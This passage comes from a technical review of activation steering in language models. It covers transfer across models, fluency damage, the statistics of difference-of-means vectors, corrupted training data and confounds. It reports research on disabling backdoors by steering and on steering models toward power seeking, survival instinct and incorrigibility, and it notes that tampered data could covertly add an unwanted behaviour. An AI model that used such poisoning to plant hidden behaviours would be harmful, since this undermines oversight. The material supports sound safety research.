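- DoLa, which uses no vector and adjusts the model's predictions by comparing token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier one.

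Function vectors and task vectors are meant to make a model perform a simple task, such as giving antonyms or translating a word, without any worked examples in the prompt. Da Silva and colleagues compared the accuracy of models using these vectors with the accuracy of the same models given five worked examples. Function vectors recovered at least 90% of the five-example accuracy in 20% of the combinations of model and task with the default settings, and in 52% after a long search for better settings. Task vectors did so in 35%. These rates are generous because they come from the best layer for each combination.

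DoLa raised one measure of accuracy on TruthfulQA from 0.26 to 0.32 on the original 7-billion-parameter Llama, which belongs to the family its inventors had tested it on. On most of the other models that measure didn't change, and on Qwen 2 72B it fell from 0.44 to 0.39. Da Silva and colleagues compared properties of the models such as vocabulary size and the number of layers and attention heads, but found no pattern that explained the differences. These figures don't carry over to averaged differences, but they suggest that a method's success on one or two models is weak evidence that it will work on another.

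Raj's results allow a smaller comparison for difference-of-means vectors. The table gives the average increase in the probability of the intended answer on new questions, or the average decrease when the aim was to suppress the behaviour.

| Model | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.168 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.163 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.081 |

Raj limited how much general ability a model could lose, so these numbers partly reflect how strongly each model can be steered before it deteriorates. Still, Llama 2 showed the largest effect of the four models, and much of the earlier evidence comes from it. Studies that use only Llama 2 may therefore overstate how well steering works on newer models.

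Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may also matter. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of SmolLM3 3B and three sizes of Qwen3. They steered the models towards 60 concepts, such as carrots or the colour red, with three activation-steering methods, including Contrastive Activation Addition. Steering was far less effective on the instruction-tuned versions, and it also became less effective as model size increased. However, they added the averaged vectors to the attention outputs of every layer, not to the residual stream at one layer. Da Silva and colleagues found that function vectors worked better on average after instruction tuning, so there seems to be no general rule.

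The 2026 studies report average effects, and none of them updates the estimate that steering shifts answers the wrong way on about a third of questions. That estimate still comes from multiple-choice tests of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The tests of averaged differences described here also cover only models with up to 14 billion parameters, so they provide little direct evidence about the largest current models.

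### Strength, fluency and written answers

Stronger steering usually produces more of the target behaviour, up to a point, but it also makes the text worse. In the experiments by Macocco and colleagues, steering methods that succeeded in inserting a concept made the text much less fluent and less relevant to the prompt, partly because the models repeated themselves. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two sizes of Gemma 2 and also found that side effects generally increased with the intended effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method for making a model more compassionate also lengthened the average response from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths.

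A multiple-choice test can't detect most of this damage, because it measures only the scores of two possible next tokens. A model may output the right letter and then write a paragraph that repeats one phrase.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues used steering to try to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger, such as a phrase in the prompt, switches on. They tested 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters, using a direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used in a probe for detecting backdoored models. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones, and no single push disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone worried about an unknown backdoor doesn't have the trigger. They also warn that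 multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

Raj tested whether multiple-choice results carry over to written text. After choosing the layers and strengths with multiple-choice questions, Raj had the four models answer 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour, with no information about whether the response came from a steered model.

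| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusals, but adding it didn't increase them. Adding and subtracting the hallucination vector had the same effect, so a fitted slope would be zero. The differences for refusal and hallucination are small, there were few prompts, and Raj did not check the judge's scores against human ratings, so the exact values are uncertain. The comparison also leaves out 12 of 288 sets of three responses because at least one response in each was unfinished after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, and excluding them makes steering look slightly safer than it was.

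### What a sound test needs

The test prompts should be separate from those used to build the vector and choose its layer and strength. Some should differ in wording or topic, since an effect can shrink by half when the topic changes. Results should include the fraction of anti-steerable examples as well as the average effect, because the average can be positive while a large minority of inputs move the wrong way.

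Most recent studies use another language model to grade open-ended answers. Macocco and colleagues compared their grading model's scores with human ratings on about 1,200 texts, using a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.78 on whether the concept was present, 0.62 on fluency and 0.46 on whether the text followed the instruction. So a grading model's scores for the target concept are more trustworthy than its scores for following the instruction.

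They also found that perplexity, a common automatic check, is a poor measure of fluency. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, so repetitive text can score well because it is easy to predict. A simpler measure, the share of distinct words in a text, followed the judge's fluency ratings more closely.

A steering strength should count as successful only if the responses are also fluent. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) accepts a strength at a given layer only if more than 28 of 32 responses are at least somewhat fluent. Without such a rule, a search for the strongest effect may select a setting where responses constantly mention the target and communicate little else.

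A random-direction control, like the one Li and colleagues used, tests whether a vector's direction matters. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), the rate of the target behaviour under vectors built from several random draws of data rose from about 0.27 at strength 2 to about 0.95 at strength 6. A random direction gave a rate between 0.16 and 0.18 at every strength.

Raj used three such controls, with 20 control vectors of each kind for every setting. The simplest were random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. Their average effect was close to zero, compared with 0.124 for the steering vectors. But a random vector may disturb the model less than a steering vector of the same length, which could explain its smaller effect. Raj therefore also adjusted the random vectors until they changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the steering vector did. Their average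 effect was still close to zero.

The remaining control kept the training examples but swapped the positive and negative labels of randomly chosen pairs before averaging. These shuffled vectors also had almost no effect on average, but they were a more demanding control than random vectors. The real vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its shuffled controls in only 72.5% of settings, compared with about 96% for random vectors, although 20 vectors are too few to estimate a 97.5th percentile precisely. A likely reason for the difference is that random swaps seldom cancel the behaviour's component of the vector completely, and rescaling the shuffled vector to full length magnifies what remains, whether it points towards the behaviour or away from it.

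Yang and colleagues compared steering with prompting on 500 concepts, building their vectors from 72 contrast pairs per concept. No activation-steering method, on either size of Gemma 2, expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt without also causing greater side effects. They used layer 20 in both models for every single-layer method, which may have put some methods at a disadvantage.

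Steering can also outperform prompting and fine-tuning, as Macocco and colleagues found when they tried to reduce toxic text. Prompts are often better at getting a model to write about a concept than at getting it to avoid one. The baseline should therefore match the intended use, whether adding a behaviour or removing one.

Finally, the test should measure general abilities, including some that were not used to choose the strength. Raj selected 55 nonzero strengths under the three-point limit on benchmark losses. On new questions from the same benchmarks, 44 of them stayed within the limit, and 40 of those 44 also kept a clear effect on the target behaviour.

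The losses were larger on tests that were not used in the selection. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems that the model solves in writing, fell by an average of 10 percentage points. The test used only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 settings, so the average is more trustworthy than the result for any one vector. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%, and it rose most where the added vector was longest relative to the activations.

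## How far do small samples and wrong labels distort the average?

A steering vector averaged from a few hundred contrast pairs usually points in nearly the same direction as one averaged from unlimited similar pairs. The more the activation differences vary from pair to pair, the more pairs are needed, sometimes thousands. Wrong labels mostly shorten the vector, while examples of some other behaviour change its direction.

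### The error of an average

We can treat the contrast pairs as independent draws from a large population of possible pairs. Let dᵢ be the activation difference for pair i, and let m be the mean difference over the whole population, which is the vector that infinitely many pairs would give. The differences have covariance matrix S. The trace of S, the sum of the variances of the entries of dᵢ, equals the expected squared distance between a single difference and m.

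Write eᵢ = dᵢ − m for the error of one difference. The steering vector v from n pairs is m plus the average of these errors, so its squared error is

|v − m|² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ eᵢ · eⱼ

When i and j are different pairs, the product eᵢ · eⱼ averages zero because the errors are independent. This leaves the n terms in which i = j, each with an average of trace(S), so

E|v − m|² = trace(S) / n

Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*, note that this formula is exact for any distribution with a finite covariance. The formula includes the total variance but not the number of dimensions, so an average of 250 differences can be accurate in a space of 4,096 dimensions if the total variance is not too large compared with the squared length of m.

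For steering, the direction of v usually matters more than its distance from m. In a high-dimensional space, the averaged error is nearly at right angles to m. By Pythagoras, the squared length of v is then about |m|² + trace(S)/n, and the cosine similarity between v and m is

cos(v, m) ≈ 1 / √(1 + r/n), where r = trace(S) / |m|²

The number r is the ratio of noise to signal in one pair. With n = 1, the formula gives the typical cosine c between a single difference and m, which is 1/√(1 + r). Rearranging gives

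r = 1/c² − 1

The table applies these formulas to three illustrative values of c.

| Typical cosine c of one difference | r | 10 pairs | 50 pairs | 100 pairs | 250 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 10.1 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

With 100 pairs, the cosine is about 0.95 at c = 0.3 but only 0.71 at c = 0.1. Reaching 0.99 would take about 500 pairs at c = 0.3 and 4,900 at c = 0.1. A cosine of 0.95 still leaves a sideways component 31% as long as the vector itself, and at 0.71 the sideways component is as large as the intended one.

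These numbers assume that the pairs are independent, but questions that a language model writes in one batch are often near copies of each other. A hundred questions made up of 20 sets of five near copies carry about as much information as 20 independent questions. The numbers also assume that the noise is spread over many directions. If most of it lies along a few, the formula for the squared error still holds, but the cosine can vary a lot from one sample to the next. Also, m is only the average for this kind of pair, so it includes any confound that the pairs share.

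Directional agreement tends to overestimate c because it compares each difference with v, which includes that difference, instead of with m. Even if the differences had no common direction, their cosine with v would average about 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 pairs. A safer estimate is the square root of the average cosine between differences from separate pairs, since that average is about c².

### Small samples make vectors too long

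By the same argument, noise increases the steering vector's expected length from |m| to about |m|√(1 + r/n). With r = 15, a vector from 10 pairs is about 58% longer than m, and a vector from 100 pairs is 7% longer.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found this pattern when it varied the number of contrast examples. As the sample grew, the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank, yet steering improved. Performance peaked at a low steering strength when there were few examples, but with more examples it kept improving at higher strengths, and the text broke down at a higher strength too. The formula offers a reason, since a small-sample vector adds more noise in other directions for each unit it moves the activations along m.

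### How quickly vectors settle in practice

Braun measured how steering vectors converge as the number of pairs grows, using 36 behaviours at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B. For each behaviour, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, with 25 trials per subset size. For most behaviours, the average cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150, so Braun used 250 pairs in the other experiments.

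The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference vector, which raises the cosines. A subset of 100 pairs makes up a fifth of the reference, and a "subset" of all 500 would match it perfectly however noisy the data were. Under the assumptions above, the expected cosine with the reference is

√((1 + r/500) / (1 + r/n))

If the differences had no common direction, the measured cosine would still be about 0.45 for 100 pairs and 0.55 for 150. But the correction is small at the values Braun found. A measured cosine of 0.90 at 100 pairs implies a cosine of about 0.87 with m, and 0.95 at 150 pairs implies about 0.93.

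Braun's data on vector lengths allow another estimate of r. A single difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. This ratio is roughly 1/c, so the most steerable behaviours have a c of about 0.5 and an r of about 3, while the least steerable have a c of at most about 0.25 and an r of at least about 15. With 100 pairs, the formula predicts a cosine of about 0.99 for the most steerable behaviours and at most about 0.93 for the least, which fits Braun's finding that vectors for more steerable behaviours settled faster.

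With 250 pairs and r = 15, the predicted cosine is 0.97. Even if r were 30, it would be 0.94. Doubling the data would barely change the vectors, so too few examples can't be the main reason some of these behaviours steer so badly.

Sampling error matters more in studies that use fewer examples. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) builds its difference-of-means vectors from 50 positive and 50 negative texts. Because the two groups are separate, the expected squared error is trace(S⁺)/50 + trace(S⁻)/50, where S⁺ and S⁻ are the covariances within each group. If trace(S⁺) + trace(S⁻) were 15 times the squared length of m, the cosine between the estimated vector and m would be about 0.88.

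Braun and colleagues report that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples varied too much to reveal any differences between kinds of prompt. With 200 to 500 examples, repeated vectors for the same kind of prompt had cosine similarities above 0.99 with each other. If r = 15, two vectors built from independent sets of 200 pairs would have a cosine similarity of only 0.93, so the repeated samples probably shared many examples or came from behaviours with a lower r.

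A vector that converges faster doesn't necessarily steer better. When Braun used instructions to show or avoid the behaviour and left out the answer letter, 10 pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 on most datasets, but these vectors steered no better overall than those that converged more slowly. The instructions probably made the differences more alike by adding the same contrast to every pair, whether or not that contrast was the best one for steering.

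### A split-half check

A researcher can estimate the sampling error without collecting more data. The method is to split the pairs at random into two halves, compute a vector from each and take the cosine similarity ρ between them. The halves share no pairs, and each has n/2, so the expected value is

ρ ≈ 1 / (1 + 2r/n)

Solving for r/n and putting the result into the earlier formula gives the cosine between the full vector and m:

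cos(v, m) ≈ √(2ρ / (1 + ρ))

Statisticians call this step from half-sample to full-sample accuracy the Spearman–Brown correction. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) gives the same formula for brain recordings and averages over many random splits, so the result doesn't depend on a single split. A split-half cosine of 0.8 implies a full-sample cosine of 0.94, and 0.5 implies 0.82.

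*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) includes this check. The split-half cosine was at least 0.91 for most vectors, which implies a cosine of at least 0.98 between the full-sample vector and the one that unlimited data would give. For the emotion and spatial image vectors of two models, the split-half cosine was between 0.45 and 0.84, which implies 0.79 to 0.96 for the full sample. A weak result for one of those vectors could therefore be partly due to noise.

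How the researcher divides the data matters too. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) built emotion directions in a speech model from recordings of ten speakers, and divided the data by speaker so that no voice appeared in both halves. The "angry" direction from one half had a cosine of 0.65 with the "angry" direction from the other, but also 0.60 with "surprise". For "happy", the two cosines were 0.60 and 0.59. A different emotion was almost as close as the same emotion in other voices. For "sad", which the model could be steered towards, the cosine between halves was 0.58 higher than the cosine with the nearest other emotion.

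About a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from shared voices. A random split of the recordings would have hidden this by putting every voice in both halves. For text, the equivalent is to split the pairs by topic, template or source, and compare ρ with the cosines between vectors for different behaviours.

### What wrong examples do to the vector

Calculations of sampling error assume that every example is labelled correctly. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, tested what happens when some are not. They used three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters (Llama 3.2, Mistral and OLMo 2) and six behaviours: coordinating with other AIs, myopic reward, power seeking, survival instinct, incorrigibility and wealth seeking. They built each vector from 800 training pairs, corrupting up to 40% of them, and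 tested it on another 200 questions. They chose the steering strength using clean data and then kept it fixed.

In one experiment, they replaced a fraction p of the pairs with strings of random characters. Random text has the same mean activation, g, on the positive and negative sides, so it cancels in the subtraction:

[(1 − p)μ⁺ + pg] − [(1 − p)μ⁻ + pg] = (1 − p)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

The expected vector keeps its direction but loses a fraction p of its length. Consistent with this, the measured cosine with the clean vector hardly changed, while the length along it fell. Random text had little effect on steering in most cases.

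In another experiment, they swapped the positive and negative labels of a fraction p of the pairs. Each group mean then contains some of the other group:

[(1 − p)μ⁺ + pμ⁻] − [(1 − p)μ⁻ + pμ⁺] = (1 − 2p)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

A swapped pair shrinks the expected vector twice as much as a random pair does, because it adds nothing and also cancels a correct pair. The vector keeps its direction until half the labels are wrong, when it is expected to be zero, and it reverses beyond that point. This assumes that the errors are unrelated to the content of the examples. If a labelling model always misjudges sarcastic answers, for instance, the errors can also change the vector's direction.

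Swapped labels also increase sampling error, because they shorten the average difference without reducing the noise. If a fraction p of the pairs have swapped labels, the typical cosine between one difference and the true direction falls from c to (1 − 2p)c, so the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy rises by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2p)².

| Share of pairs that are wrong | Remaining length, random text | Remaining length, swapped labels | Pairs needed with swapped labels |
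|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.8 times as many |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 6.3 times as many |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 25 times as many |

Anderson and colleagues found that steering clearly weakened for most behaviours once more than about 20% of the labels were swapped. Much of this loss occurred because the swaps shortened the vector while the steering strength stayed fixed. They point out that choosing the strength again after building the vector would remove most of the damage, though this requires some correctly labelled test questions.

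Examples of a different behaviour are more harmful because they change the direction. If a fraction p of the pairs comes from a behaviour whose own steering vector is w, the expected result is

(1 − p)v + pw

Suppose v and w have the same length and p is 30%. If their cosine similarity is −0.67, the mixture points 24 degrees away from v, and its component along v is half as long as v. If their cosine similarity is 0.80, the mixture points 11 degrees away from v, and its component along v is 94% as long as v.

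In the experiments, the effect of mixing in examples of another behaviour depended on how similar the two behaviours' vectors were. The vectors for coordinating with other AIs and for incorrigibility had a cosine of −0.67, and adding incorrigibility examples to the coordination data weakened coordination and strengthened incorrigibility. The vectors for coordination and power seeking had a cosine of 0.80. When behaviours were this similar, the effects were smaller and less consistent, and in several cases the added examples improved steering towards the intended behaviour. They usually still shifted the model towards the other behaviour, but in a few cases on Mistral and OLMo 2 they did not.

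Overall, steering still worked when up to about 10–20% of the training data was corrupted in any of these ways. The limit may be lower for other behaviours, because the researchers deliberately chose six that steer well on clean data. The figure also covers only the intended behaviour. Someone who tampers with the data could add a second behaviour while the intended one still seems to work. A test of general ability might not reveal this, because scores on 100 general-knowledge questions barely changed when the researchers steered with corrupted vectors.

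### Averages that resist outliers

A robust mean is an estimate designed to stay accurate when some of the data are wrong. The method that worked best for Anderson and colleagues comes from Lee and Valiant and has three steps:

1. Make a rough estimate of the centre from part of the data. The original method divides this part into chunks, averages each chunk and takes the median of the averages separately for every entry.
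2. Find the points farthest from this centre and remove their influence.
3. Average the offsets of the remaining points from the centre, and add the result to the rough estimate.

For steering, the researcher applies this separately to the positive and negative activations and subtracts the two results. When the corruption was random text, the robust vectors steered as well as vectors from clean data until corruption exceeded 30%. When labels were swapped, they came close to the clean result except at 40% corruption. In that case the robust method restored much of the vector's lost length but hardly changed its angle, so adjusting the steering strength might have worked about as well. When the corruption was examples of an opposed behaviour, the method removed most of the damage. It did almost no harm on clean data.

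The method was less reliable when the foreign examples came from a similar behaviour. In one test, the researchers mixed power-seeking examples into wealth-seeking data, and the robust vector was closer to power seeking than the ordinary average was. The method had apparently discarded genuine wealth-seeking examples as outliers, since distance from the centre is a poor way to identify foreign examples when both groups lie in the same region.

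Even a swapped pair can be hard to recognise by distance. Its difference scatters around −m instead of m, so its expected squared distance from m is trace(S) + 4|m|², compared with trace(S) for a correct pair. When trace(S) is 15 times |m|² (r = 15), the swapped pair is only about 13% farther from m, which is easy to miss among the ordinary variation between pairs.

The theory behind these estimators gives little assurance that they will work for steering. Lee and Valiant's theorem assumes independent, uncorrupted samples, and with its stated constants it requires more than 20 billion of them even at its loosest settings. Lee and Valiant didn't try to reduce those constants, but the method's success with 800 corrupted pairs is an experimental result that the theorem doesn't predict.

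Other robust estimators have guarantees against corrupted data, but they require far more samples than dimensions. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, explain that the standard results need a sample size on the order of the number of dimensions divided by the square of the corrupted fraction. For 4,096 dimensions and 10% corruption, that is about 410,000 samples, before any constant factor. The guaranteed error is about as small as the corrupted fraction, up to a logarithmic factor. With fewer samples, even the average of the correct points has a larger error than that. If every entry has a variance of 1, for example, the average of 800 correct points is off by about √(4,096/800) = 2.3, compared with a guaranteed error of about 0.1.

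A shortage of samples can also make an estimator discard good data. Several methods look for a direction in which the points vary more than clean data should, then remove the points farthest out along it. If clean data has variance 1 in every direction, the largest measured variance is close to 1 when samples are plentiful, but about 4 by chance when there are only as many samples as dimensions. A threshold meant for large samples then flags the clean data as corrupt, and the method keeps deleting points.

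Anderson and Phillips compared ways of estimating a mean from 500 artificial points in 500 dimensions, with a tenth of the points corrupted. The ordinary mean had an error of 2.47, and a standard filtering method had an error of 13.49. After they raised the filter's threshold to allow for the small sample, its error fell to 1.07, about the same as averaging only the clean points. When none of the data were corrupted, no method noticeably beat the ordinary mean.

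They also tested the estimators on activations for the word "field" from four small language models, mixing sentences about farmland with sentences about areas of study. A method called quantum entropy scoring, which looks for outliers in many directions at once, recovered the farmland mean almost perfectly. That success didn't carry over to the later steering experiments by Anderson and colleagues, where the method often found no outliers. In those experiments, most of the alternatives to Lee and Valiant's method gave nearly the same vector as the ordinary average. Applying a robust mean to the paired differences, instead of to each group separately, didn't consistently improve the results either.

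With 8,068 training examples instead of 800, results varied less between runs, but corruption had much the same effect and Lee and Valiant's method still removed only part of it. This fits the formulas, in which neither (1 − 2p) nor the rotation towards w depends on n. The result also suggests that a small sample isn't the only obstacle for robust estimators, although 8,068 examples is still far below what their guarantees require.

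If the examples come in known groups, comparing the groups may be easier than looking for individual outliers. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of five pairs of opposed instructions, using 100 questions per pair. At each layer, it kept the largest set of directions whose cosines with each other were all above 0.7, and averaged only those. In comparisons at the same layer and strength, the filtered vector beat the full average 67% of the time and also produced more coherent text. However, a pilot test selected filtering for only 6 of 60 combinations of model and concept. Filtering would also keep an error that most of the instructions share.

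## What else does the average pick up?

A difference of means contains every feature whose average level differs between the positive and negative examples. The target behaviour is one of them, and topic, length, tone or wording may be others. Collecting more examples of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of this mixture but doesn't remove the unwanted features from it.

### Why confounds survive averaging

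Suppose an activation is roughly a sum of feature directions, as the linear representation hypothesis proposes, with each direction fₖ multiplied by the strength zₖ of its feature. Write z̄ₖ⁺ and z̄ₖ⁻ for the average strength of feature k in the positive and negative examples. The expected difference of means is then

m = (z̄ₜ⁺ − z̄ₜ⁻) fₜ + Σₖ (z̄ₖ⁺ − z̄ₖ⁻) fₖ

where fₜ is the direction of the target behaviour and the sum covers all other features.

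The vector m also includes any feature whose average differs between the two groups. For example, if 70% of the sycophantic answers in a dataset are about health but only 40% of the honest ones are, m contains 0.3 times the health direction, and adding more examples in the same proportions doesn't change this. A feature with the same average in both groups adds only sampling error, even if it varies a lot between examples.

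Let b be the length of the confound part of m divided by the length of the target part, and suppose that the two parts are at right angles. Let r again be the ratio of noise to signal in one pair, now measured against the target part alone. The formula for sampling error becomes

cos(v, fₜ) ≈ 1 / √(1 + b² + r/n)

Only the last term shrinks as the number of pairs n grows. The table shows the cosine for r = 15.

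| Confound relative to target (b) | 50 pairs | 250 pairs | 1,000 pairs | Unlimited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A random split-half check can't detect a confound, because both halves contain it. The confound even makes the vector look more reliable. With r = 15 and 250 pairs, the expected cosine between the two halves is 0.89 without a confound and 0.94 when b = 1. Directional agreement also rises, because all the differences share the confound's direction as well as the behaviour's.

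Matched pairs share a question, so subtracting their activations cancels confounds from the question but leaves those from the answers. For example, refusals tend to be short and apologetic, so a refusal vector may also make answers shorter and more apologetic unless the negative examples are equally short and apologetic.

Matched pairs can still produce a topic-specific vector if they are all about one topic. The topic itself cancels, but the average is the difference between, say, sycophantic and honest answers about politics. If the model represents sycophancy somewhat differently on other topics, the vector will work less well on them. This may be why Raj's sycophancy vectors lost about half their effect on a new topic.

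### A planted topic

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from a confound by introducing one deliberately. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering open-ended text towards given concepts. They used the model's activations to group the benchmark's instructions into five topic clusters, then built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, while in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single cluster.

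For each concept, they subtracted the mean of all the concepts' averages from that concept's average. That overall mean includes the target concept, but this only shortens the vector, as it did for Venhoff and colleagues. So the result is still a difference of means, with all the other concepts as the negative group.

A judge model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any of them is low. The vectors scored 0.565 with the natural mix of topics and 0.306 with the skewed mix, a drop of 46%.

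The skewed vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.849 with the direction of the planted topic. At that maximum, 72% of the vector's squared length (0.849²) came from the topic. The remainder, 53% as long as the whole vector, had to contain the target concept and any other errors.

Xenos and colleagues then removed the topic direction from the skewed vectors, and the score rose to 0.583, slightly above the score for balanced data. So the skewed examples still contained a good direction for each concept, but the topic made up most of the vector. Raising the steering strength would not have separated the concept from the topic, because it strengthens both equally.

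The skew was extreme, and a researcher who already knows which topic to delete could balance the examples instead. An unknown confound is harder to deal with, but Xenos and colleagues also have a projection method that uses no topic labels, and it scored 0.543 on the skewed data.

### How the wording changes the direction

Braun compared seven kinds of prompt. The resulting vectors had cosines with each other between 0.07 and 0.86, but none steered clearly better than the rest. Each vector may combine a common part, which does the steering, with a part that depends on the wording. If the wording parts are unrelated to each other and the common part is s times as long as each vector, the cosine between two vectors is s². The common part would then be 93% as long as each vector for a cosine of 0.86, and 26% as long for a cosine of 0.07.

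Another explanation is that a model has several directions that produce the same behaviour, and different wordings yield different ones. In that case, there is no single pure vector to recover, and a low cosine similarity between two vectors doesn't mean that either is wrong.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) has evidence for both explanations. They built vectors in nine ways, mostly as differences of means, and tested them on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two gambling tasks from psychology, and self-report with two questionnaires, one about general personality and one about willingness to do risky things. In one gambling task, the player decides how many cards to turn over, knowing that a losing card ends the round, and in the other, how far to pump up a balloon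 that may burst.

The nine methods drew on four sources. The table shows the median effect of each, measured in standard deviations of the effects of random directions. Kocielnik and colleagues counted an effect as real if it exceeded 3.5 standard deviations.

| Source of the examples | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the task | 6.2 | 33.4 on risk, 6.9 on personality |
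| The model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of people who like or avoid risk | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles that never mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors built from descriptions made the models describe themselves as risk-takers but didn't make them take more risks. Their effect on behaviour didn't pass the threshold in any of 40 combinations of method, model and task. Vectors built from the models' own choices did change behaviour, passing the threshold in all 16 combinations, but barely affected the questionnaire answers. Even steering at eight times the usual strength didn't change these results.

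Only the task instructions affected both, and much of their effect on behaviour came from wording. One instruction told the model to "Flip as many cards as possible", which contrasts large numbers with small ones as well as risk with caution. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for such cues, including quantities, task wording and answer format, and removed them from the vectors. The instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on behaviour, and this remaining effect was not distinguishable from that of random directions at any strength. The vectors from the models' own choices kept 74%.

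The 32% result may underestimate the effect on risk-taking. Choosing a larger number is part of taking a risk in these tasks, so the removal probably deleted some of the intended behaviour too. But twelve directions can't cover every possible cue, and any cue that remains makes the surviving effect look larger than it should.

Removing the directions of the own-choice vectors from the instruction vectors, or the other way round, left about 92% of the effect on behaviour, which supports the idea that several separate directions can produce one behaviour. But the vectors from the models' own choices don't seem to represent risk-taking in general either, because they kept only 7% of their effect on the other task. The game itself is a likely confound. For the card task, the researchers compared boards on which the model tended to turn over many cards with boards on which it turned over few,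 so the vector may partly encode how favourable the board is.

A questionnaire is therefore a poor test of a vector that is supposed to change behaviour. When Kocielnik and colleagues added a vector for behaviour to a vector for self-report, the models' behaviour and self-reports moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. When they reversed the self-report vector, the models claimed to be more cautious while acting more riskily, or the opposite, in 69–89% of cases, depending on the model.

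### Written pairs or the model's own outputs

An experiment with a small model suggests that a few carefully matched texts can work better than a large sample of real outputs. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics by editing its weights directly. Qwen tended to repeat the same lines until it reached its length limit. After Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, Qwen's accuracy on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

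*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes, from Astra's published logs, how Astra used a difference of means to find the direction to change. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of useful reasoning and a version of it that went round in circles. It then took the difference between the average activations over the looping texts and over the useful ones, and changed the output weights of two layers to reverse whatever they added along this direction. The same edit with a random direction raised accuracy on training problems only from about 9% to 12.5%, while early versions with the loop direction reached 33–48%.

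Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that this edit is a form of activation steering, since it pushes activations along a fixed direction with a strength that depends linearly on the current activation. They also found that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a substantially more effective direction than Qwen's real outputs.

A likely reason is that the two halves of a written pair contain the same reasoning and differ mainly in repetition. In real outputs, loops come late in long responses, often on problems that the model is failing to solve. A vector built from real outputs may therefore also encode position in the text and problem difficulty.

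Barry used a simple repetition detector to label the tokens in Qwen's own outputs, computed a direction from their average activations, and found a smaller advantage when comparing this direction with Astra's.

| Test | Astra's written pairs | Qwen's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 51.7% | 47.8% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 69.6% | 65.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 59.7% | 60.4% |

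To choose which weights to edit, Barry used an optimisation that limited the effect on useful reasoning, and this may have compensated for a worse direction. The benefit of written pairs therefore probably depends on the rest of the method. Looping is also unusually easy to write on purpose, since one only has to repeat a line. Writing four pairs that isolate something like power seeking would be much harder.

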